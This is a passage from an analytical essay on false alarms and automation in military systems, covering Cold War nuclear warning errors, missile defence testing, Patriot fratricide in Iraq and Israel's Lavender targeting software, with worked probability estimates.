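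There is no agreed unit for measuring enmity either, and the leaders who set its level may not represent the people who would suffer in the disaster. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that knows its own preferences, but a government's scientists, generals and elected leaders may disagree widely about how bad defeat would be.

A state may even be wrong about whether it is in a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. In the one-shot calculation, a state that is certain to lose if it waits will accept a 15% risk of disaster. If its real chance of losing is only 10%, and the weapon fails harmlessly half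 the time, the same reasoning does not justify deploying it when the risk of disaster exceeds 1.5%, unless winning brings some further gain.

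## Cold War warning systems that raised false alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on automated systems to warn of a nuclear attack decades before modern AI. Officers on both sides knew the systems could be wrong but kept them running because they feared a surprise attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from one country to the other, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum of June 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that these short flight times made a partly automated system necessary. He wrote that the system would sometimes make mistakes and that people would have to catch them.

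The American system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track missiles in flight. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado combined the data. They sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call.

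According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the highest level, which brings in the president. Since no attack came, all 147 possible threats were false positives. The computers and communications equipment also produced errors of their own, which NORAD officials thought happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

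The computers were also inadequate. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that NORAD had to put off 49 warning requirements because its machines lacked capacity. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of the false alarms below. GAO blamed scattered management and an order to use standard military computers. The United States wanted a warning system because it feared the Soviet Union, but that fear doesn't explain why the system was so weak.

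### A simulated attack and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays and spread to the other command posts. NORAD had been testing software on the computers it used to watch for real attacks. It had wanted a separate test system but could not get the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, according to a later document collection from the Archive.

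Within a minute of the false alarm on November 9, 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed no attack. In a report attached to Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes, and says that the test data that caused the alarm went out for three minutes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

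The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts. NORAD checked that the lines were open by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarm of 3 June. At 2:25 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. About two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already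 landed. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the alarm began.

Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. Even so, 24 minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way of ending the incident, which Podvig finds too generous. The conference led to further precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had judged the data false.

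On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning came back. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although by then people knew the system was producing errors. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display and 13 minutes after the conference call ended.

NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor readings before alerting crews. A separate test centre, built after the 1979 alarm, cost $16 million. The United States could make all these changes while keeping a warning system in operation.

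### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had a stronger reason to hurry, because its ground radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and satellites could extend this to perhaps 30. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that the satellite system, Oko, entered service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today notes that the ground radars also showed nothing unusual. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he knew he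 had been right.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the Soviet satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out such background light, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up in a way that let it in. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat instead of admitting that the hardware had been rushed into service.

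Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more missiles would not have helped the Americans in 1979, when the display showed a full-scale attack. Their best evidence of a false alarm was that working sensors had detected no missiles. A system that produces more convincing false alarms therefore needs a better independent check, and judgement alone may not provide one.

The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to act, and Soviet planning at the time relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues are less certain about how a launch would have been authorised. A confirmed alarm could have been very dangerous without leading automatically to war.

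### The KGB's computer model

The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, also had a programme to detect preparations for an attack before any missile was launched. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss" such preparations. Officers who fear missing a sign of war tend to report more harmless events as suspicious.

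The Soviet Union built a computer model to assess its strength relative to the United States. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review later declassified, says the model was intended to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the review's description of a database with more than 40,000 weighted elements. Radar could not quickly disprove a warning from such a model. If the model treated Soviet weakness as a sign of danger, and the Soviet Union was getting weaker, its warnings could persist even if the United States had no intention of attacking.

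It was also hard to choose which signs of an attack to watch for. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general telling East German intelligence that a real attack might produce few of the expected preparations, because about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. The general also said that a long list of indicators could mislead, because Western governments took many of the listed measures for other reasons.

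It is doubtful that the model had much influence in 1983. According to the American review, Soviet leaders depended heavily on it during the war scare. But Wolf's note shows that the KGB created a special division for RYaN only in July 1984. By August, the KGB had earmarked 300 posts for the programme but was still revising its indicators and working out how to organise the division. Officers had been collecting information since 1981, but this is weak evidence that a finished computer system was guiding Soviet decisions in 1983.

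The Soviet fear of attack is better documented. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that important Soviet leaders believed a surprise attack was becoming more likely. It criticised American analysts who in 1984 had confidently dismissed the war scare as propaganda. Other documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating their fear for political advantage.

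The board also proposed a remedy that closely resembles the alarm rule. Analysts should estimate both how likely each explanation is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. American officials might then have avoided military exercises that looked like preparations for war, even if they thought the Soviet fear was probably feigned, because avoiding the exercises would have done far less harm than wrongly dismissing a real fear.

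### How certain a warning would have to be

Launching nuclear weapons because of a warning requires much more certainty than taking precautions. If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as a late response, the alarm rule permits a launch only when the probability that the alarm is real is at least 100/101, or about 99%.

A low base rate makes that threshold extremely hard to reach. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 per year and the system is certain to detect it. Over the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, the expected number of real attacks would be 0.0015. With 147 false alarms in the same period, each alarm would have about a 0.001% chance of being real. Even an alarm that led to a threat assessment conference would have only about a 0.04% chance.

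To raise that 0.04% to 99%, officers would need evidence about 270,000 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm. If a sensor always detects an attack and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, its alarm is only 100 times as likely in a real attack. It would take alarms from three such sensors to reach 99%, and their errors would have to be independent. In the June 1980 false alarms, several displays were receiving bad data from the same equipment.

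The estimate changes greatly in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in a particular week were 10%, and serious false alarms continued at a rate of four in 18 months, an alarm that week would have about a 66% chance of being real. Launching would still fail the 99% test, but the people making the decision would be under far more pressure than on an ordinary night.

Starting bomber engines requires much less certainty because crews can shut them down again. If losing the bombers on the ground were 10,000 times as bad as starting the engines unnecessarily, starting them would be justified when the chance of a real attack was above about 0.01%, so it could be reasonable to respond to an alarm that was almost certainly false. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's action on 3 June prudent. The case for starting the engines was weaker on 6 June, when NORAD was deliberately running the equipment that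 had produced the earlier error.

Even a reversible precaution can alarm the other side. After the November 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked American officials whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own. One official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones, according to the National Security Archive.

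### Weapons that can survive an attack

Launching quickly does not stop missiles already on their way. In the alarm rule, the harm from a missed warning is therefore the extra loss from responding after the missiles land instead of before. If an attack would destroy all of a country's weapons on the ground, waiting could leave it unable to retaliate. An enemy that expected this might also be more willing to attack.

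If enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack, for instance on submarines at sea, it can wait to see whether a warning is real and still respond. Missing a real warning then does less harm, but a mistaken launch is just as disastrous. If a mistaken launch becomes 1,000 times as bad as a late response, instead of 100 times, the probability of a real attack needed to justify launching rises from 99% to 99.9%. The country therefore has little reason to act on a warning it cannot confirm. Its enemy also has less to gain from a surprise attack, so a real attack is less likely.

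In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. This was expensive and led to crashes with nuclear weapons aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in 1980 that improved warning had allowed SAC to keep its bombers on the ground instead. This reduced the danger of crashes but made the United States more dependent on a fallible warning system, because SAC had to prepare the bombers for take-off whenever a warning appeared, however unlikely it seemed.

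Weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order their launch. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from submarines could quickly destroy many American sensors and command posts. The Soviet Union tried to solve a similar problem in the 1980s with Perimeter, a semi-automatic retaliation system. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. This reduced the need to launch on an early warning, but it made the decision to retaliate depend on those few officers and a partly automated system.

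### Whether the safeguards worked

Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" in November 1979. After the June alarms, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the whole system had worked properly, because people recognised the machine's errors and prevented any irrevocable action. They said the country had not been close to nuclear war. The objection has merit, because officers at several posts compared separate sources of information and quickly recognised that the reported attacks were false.

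According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before he intended to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that other systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the 3 a.m. hour.

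The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, also warns that a future error may coincide with a crisis. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had good reason to think an attack unlikely before they looked at their screens, so their success is weaker evidence of how they would have acted if they had already been expecting one.

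A few near misses also provide little evidence about the rate of disaster. If the alarms of November 1979, 3 June and 6 June 1980, and September 1983 were independent and carried the same risk, their safe outcomes are compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 53% per alarm, at the 95% confidence level. Even 147 safe outcomes cannot rule out a risk of 2%. With nearly 100 such alarms a year, that risk would produce about two expected disasters annually.

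These limits do not show that the risk was anywhere near that high. The records are better evidence than the count because they describe how officers found the errors. Independent sensors contradicted the false displays, which is a good reason to value that safeguard, though it would not work against a fault that also affected the sensors. In 1985, GAO reported that NORAD had fixed the known causes of the errors but that "the false events have not stopped".

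### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments keep much of the design of their nuclear warning systems secret, so the public does not know how much these systems use AI as of 2026. Public commitments have mostly concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should retain control over that decision. This commitment does not rule out using AI to sort sensor data, judge whether an attack is under way or suggest a response.

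Podvig argues that keeping a person in charge of the final decision guarantees little if that person depends on information from a computer. In June 1980, officers gave weight to random numbers on a display even though they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. An assessment from a sophisticated AI system might be more persuasive than those numbers. Calling NORAD for confirmation would not necessarily help if its officers could not explain the assessment either.

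AI could still be useful if it filtered out false signals faster and left people more time to think. But it would provide an independent check only if it used different data or made different errors from the system it was checking. The AI's failure rate would be hard to establish. Developers could measure false positives using decades of data on harmless launches, reflections and equipment faults, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. They would have to estimate false negatives from simulations, and an enemy might attack in a way the simulations left out.

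## Missile defences fielded before they were reliable

A false alarm at a warning centre does little harm unless someone acts on it. Missile defences act on alarms by firing at whatever their sensors and computers identify as a threat. The United States has relied on two such systems that had known weaknesses. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) protects American territory from small numbers of long-range missiles, and its main danger is a false negative, which lets a warhead through. Patriot protects troops and bases from aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its worst errors in Iraq in 2003 were false positives, which led it to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

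### The order to deploy by 2004

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered GMD to be deployed by 2004. Earlier that year, his administration had withdrawn from a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences. The administration said the United States urgently needed protection from missiles that North Korea, Iran and Iraq might build, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) by the American Physical Society (APS).

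GMD is designed to ram a warhead while it coasts through space, a phase that lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea. Satellites and radars track the missile, and an interceptor rocket carries a "kill vehicle" towards it. The kill vehicle uses an infrared sensor to locate the warhead, then destroys it by colliding with it. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

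To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. Many of the designs used by the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, existed only as prototypes. The agency put most of the interceptors into their silos before one of the same design had hit a target in a test.

GAO warned in 2003 that the deadline could harm the programme in the long run, as its later report *Ground-based Midcourse Defense* recounts. The Pentagon's test office had made 50 recommendations about testing in August 2000, and GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) found that the Missile Defense Agency would not finish many of the resulting changes before it began deployment. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reported that flight-test delays had kept the agency from verifying how well the system worked. It also called the performance of some interceptors questionable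 because the programme had neglected quality control.

The 2006 audit gives good evidence that the deadline was partly to blame. The agency was following a more careful process for weapons it was not about to deploy, such as an airborne laser, so it knew how to do better. But the deadline can't be the only cause, because an expert panel had already called the missile defence programme a "rush to failure" in 1998.

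North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, about 13 years after the first interceptors went into their silos. Officials could not have known this in 2002, and a country that waits for its enemy's first successful test before it starts building a defence may be years too late. But they could have kept developing GMD and tested it properly before deploying it. In hindsight, a few more years of testing would have put the United States in very little extra danger.

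### The test record

The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system since 1999, or 55%. If that count leaves out the December 2023 hit that Janes reported, the record is 12 out of 21, or 57%. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists only a simulated GMD intercept for fiscal year 2025.

Twelve hits in 21 tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 34% to about 78%. The overall hit rate also combines three kinds of kill vehicle with different records, so it may not be a good estimate for any of them.

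The tests were easier than a real attack would be. In every successful test, the agency chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that flew as far as an intercontinental missile. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the kill vehicle to use the difference. The success rate against an enemy trying to defeat the system is therefore probably below 57%, though nobody knows by how much.

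Official assessments of this record differ. DOT&E says GMD has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its supporting sensors are available. GAO concluded in 2016 that the tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*. DOT&E also says it cannot fully assess the wider missile defence system without a detailed simulation, which the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding in fiscal year 2024.

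GMD has never faced a real attack, so its operators learn mainly from tests. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and few spare interceptors are available. The US Navy, by contrast, tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and still tests it about five times a year.

### Firing four interceptors at one warhead

The United States plans to make up for unreliable interceptors by firing four or five at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 57% chance of hitting and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is 1 − 0.43⁴, or about 97%.

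Independence is a strong assumption, because the interceptors share designs, factories and sources of tracking data. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw that makes all of them miss. For the average success rate to remain 57%, interceptors without the flaw must hit 0.57/0.8, or about 71%, of the time. The chance that at least one of four hits is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.29⁴) ≈ 79%

| Interceptors fired | Chance of a hit if misses are independent | Chance of a hit with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
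|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 80% |

The warhead now gets through a four-shot salvo about 21% of the time instead of 3%. Firing more interceptors hardly helps, since the chance of a hit can never exceed 80%. Single-shot tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because a single interceptor has the same success rate in both.

A miss is also evidence that the remaining interceptors may fail. After the first miss, the probability of a shared flaw rises from 20% to about 47%, and the next interceptor's chance of hitting falls from 57% to about 38%. A commander who expects every shot to have the same chance of hitting will be too confident after a miss.

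The 20% figure is invented, but shared flaws do occur. In 2012, GAO reported that the agency had discovered a design problem in a new version of the interceptor that was already in production. The cost of flight tests to confirm that the new version worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. Mixing interceptors of different designs in a salvo would give some protection against such a flaw.

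Mixing designs would not help much against good decoys. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can hide the warhead inside another balloon. If the sensors can't tell the objects apart, the defender may fire all four interceptors at the wrong one. The defender could instead fire at everything, but at four interceptors per object, a stock of 44 is enough for only 11 objects, such as one warhead and ten convincing decoys.

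A defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it had destroyed the warhead, and firing again only if necessary. The agency has never tested GMD this way, and APS doubts that the system's sensors could reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. The only salvo test took place in March 2019, when the agency fired two interceptors at one target and the first destroyed it (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*). GAO found that the agency had repeatedly postponed this test over 13 years, according to *Missile Defense in Trouble?* in The National Interest.

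### Repairs and a delayed replacement

The agency has made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle. The Pentagon cancelled the most recent, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, in 2019 after its cost had more than tripled. GAO found that the agency and its contractors had failed to deal with technical risks despite many warnings from experts (Defense Daily, *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*).

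The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles on each rocket. The Pentagon told the agency to hurry it into service from 2028, and in 2024 GAO warned that the plan again overlapped design with production and that its schedule was optimistic. Motor problems have since delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). In August 2026 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2026), still expected the critical design review later that year.

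The agency also fielded a new radar in Alaska in late 2021 without verifying that it could trigger the interceptors. The radar, which should help GMD tell warheads from decoys, first tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile in a live test in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025).

### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

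In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, says that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

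In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to control each engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was proud of Patriot's performance. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers of relying on automation, but the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training.

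During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone on the coalition side.

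Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

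The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification system, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

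The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They broke no rules. An American investigation reached the same conclusion and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry concluded that the rules of engagement were too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

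Commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created the false appearance of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for the missile and instead homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

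The new safeguard failed because the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that requires their intervention for one minute after a day of boredom.

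The Defense Science Board identified three broader problems. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units did not share enough information. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

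These rare errors mattered because real threats were rare too. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 coalition flights, but Hawley counts just 11 engagements in all, and friendly aircraft were the victims in 18% of them. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. This suggests that the case for quick, automatic action was much stronger against ballistic missiles than against anti-radiation missiles.

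Deploying Patriot was probably still the right decision. Commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads, and nine hits could have killed far more than three people. But narrower criteria, working identification equipment and better training would have reduced the danger to aircraft without giving up the defence against ballistic missiles. Some of these changes would not have taken long to arrange.

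The errors also left the troops less protected. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. In Hawley's view, this removed Patriot from combat, and Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended only by luck.

The Army later gave its crews more ways to question the computer's output and trained them on incidents like those of 2003. It did not greatly lengthen their training, which Hawley considered too short for so complex a job. Such mistakes can also happen without automation, or at least without Patriot's. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down another US Navy F/A-18, as recounted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

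### A wasted interceptor and a dead pilot

A needless GMD launch of four interceptors wastes about $280 million, or about $70 million each. If losing a city is at least 1,000 times as bad as wasting that salvo, the alarm rule favours firing whenever the chance of a real warhead is above roughly 0.1%. Many false positives are therefore acceptable, as long as enough interceptors remain for a real attack and no other country mistakes a launch for an attack on itself.

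A Patriot false positive can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. If similar numbers of people are at risk in the battery and the aircraft, firing in self-defence makes sense only when the threat is more likely real than not. The battery's crew bears the risk of holding fire, but friendly pilots bear the risk of its firing too readily, so it is unsurprising that rules written for the battery's self-defence gave the pilots too little protection.

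This difference affects how much unreliability is acceptable in each system. An interceptor that misses half the time may still be worth having if launching it harms nobody, but a system that kills friendly crews can do more harm than good even if it hits everything it aims at.

### Whether some defence is better than none

All else being equal, a defence that might stop a nuclear warhead is better than no defence. Even a 20% chance of saving a city is valuable. The defence may also deter an enemy with only a few missiles, because it can't be sure that any of them will get through.

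However, APS expects GMD to cost around $90 billion, and deploying it early made it harder to change course. In 2012, a National Academies review recommended new interceptors, more radars and a different way of firing. The Pentagon apparently thought starting again was infeasible and kept making smaller improvements. The 2002 decision was therefore partly a choice to have some defence soon rather than wait for a better one.

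A defence can also do harm if leaders trust it too much. Suppose that, without one, a president avoids confronting North Korea, which leaves a 1% chance that North Korea fires a single missile at an American city. With a defence, the president believes it is 97% effective and takes a harder line, which raises the chance of a launch to 10%. The president thinks the risk of losing the city has fallen to 0.3%. If the defence is actually 79% effective, the risk has risen to 2.1%, about twice the risk without a defence.

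There is some evidence of such overconfidence. In October 2017, President Donald Trump told Fox News that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97% of the time. That is close to the success rate for four independent shots, but he was describing a single shot. The remark doesn't show that this belief changed any decision. The evidence from Patriot is stronger, because the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the system's apparent success in 1991.

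The Missile Defense Agency says that testing sends other countries a credible message about American defences and so makes missiles less valuable to them. A defence that enemies believe in could deter an attack even if it didn't work. This assumption is why the tolerated failure rate is so high when a rival's threat is severe. But a public failure would weaken the message, so the agency has an incentive to avoid difficult tests, and easy tests may mislead the president as well as the enemy about how well the defences work.

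An enemy that takes the defence seriously may also build more missiles. Suppose it responds to GMD by building and firing five missiles instead of one, and the United States fires four interceptors at each. With a 20% chance of a shared flaw, about one warhead gets through on average, the same as if the enemy had fired one missile and there were no defence. If the interceptors miss independently, the average is only about 0.17, so the defence would still be well worth having.

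Russia and China have responded to American missile defences, though it is hard to say how much GMD in particular contributed. President Vladimir Putin has presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as ways to defeat these defences. The US Defense Department says China gives the same justification for developing decoys and missiles with several warheads. Both countries have other reasons to modernise their forces, and their arsenals are far too large for 44 interceptors to stop. But APS notes that they worry about how far the American programme might grow, and military planners who must look 20 years ahead tend to plan for the worst case.

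That worry has become more reasonable. Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, is meant to stop attacks by any adversary. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, this abandons a long-standing consensus that the United States should build defences only against small arsenals such as North Korea's and rely on deterrence against Russia and China.

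## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli intelligence system, is the best-known example of software that helps an army choose which people to attack. Mistakes in this kind of targeting can kill civilians on the other side, whereas the Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 killed airmen from their own side. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the most serious claims about Lavender.

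Those claims come mainly from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, which began after a Hamas-led attack killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The officers said Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

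### From a score to a strike

Lavender learned from data on known militants, then searched surveillance records for people with similar traits. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists traits a machine of this kind could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, call the method positive-unlabelled learning. The software learns from some confirmed militants, but nobody has confirmed that everyone else is a civilian. A person's score measures their resemblance to the known militants, so a score of 90 need not mean a 90% chance that they are a militant.

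In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and analysts spent a long time checking the evidence against each one. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The army had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified about 90% of them. The army then let officers act on Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the person was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

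Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house. The air force then bombed the house, usually with unguided bombs if he was junior. Officers recalled that they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. The limit fell to five at one point, then rose again. To kill some senior commanders, the army approved strikes that it expected would also kill more than 100 civilians.

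The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. The officers disagreed about how long the mass strikes on junior militants lasted. One said they stopped after a week or two, while another described the list growing to tens of thousands several weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

### What a 90% sample can establish

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That number is only a rough estimate because the error rate comes from a sample. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, for example, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to about 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

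The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous when the base rate is low. Suppose 40,000 of Gaza's residents were militants and Lavender classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else correctly. It would have marked 36,000 militants and about 226,000 other people. The actual list was far shorter, so the 90% must describe the people on it. Lavender would have had to classify more than 99.8% of some 2.26 million non-militants correctly to mark only 3,700 of them, and one in ten of its targets would still have been wrong. Checking only the people on the list can't show how many militants the system missed.

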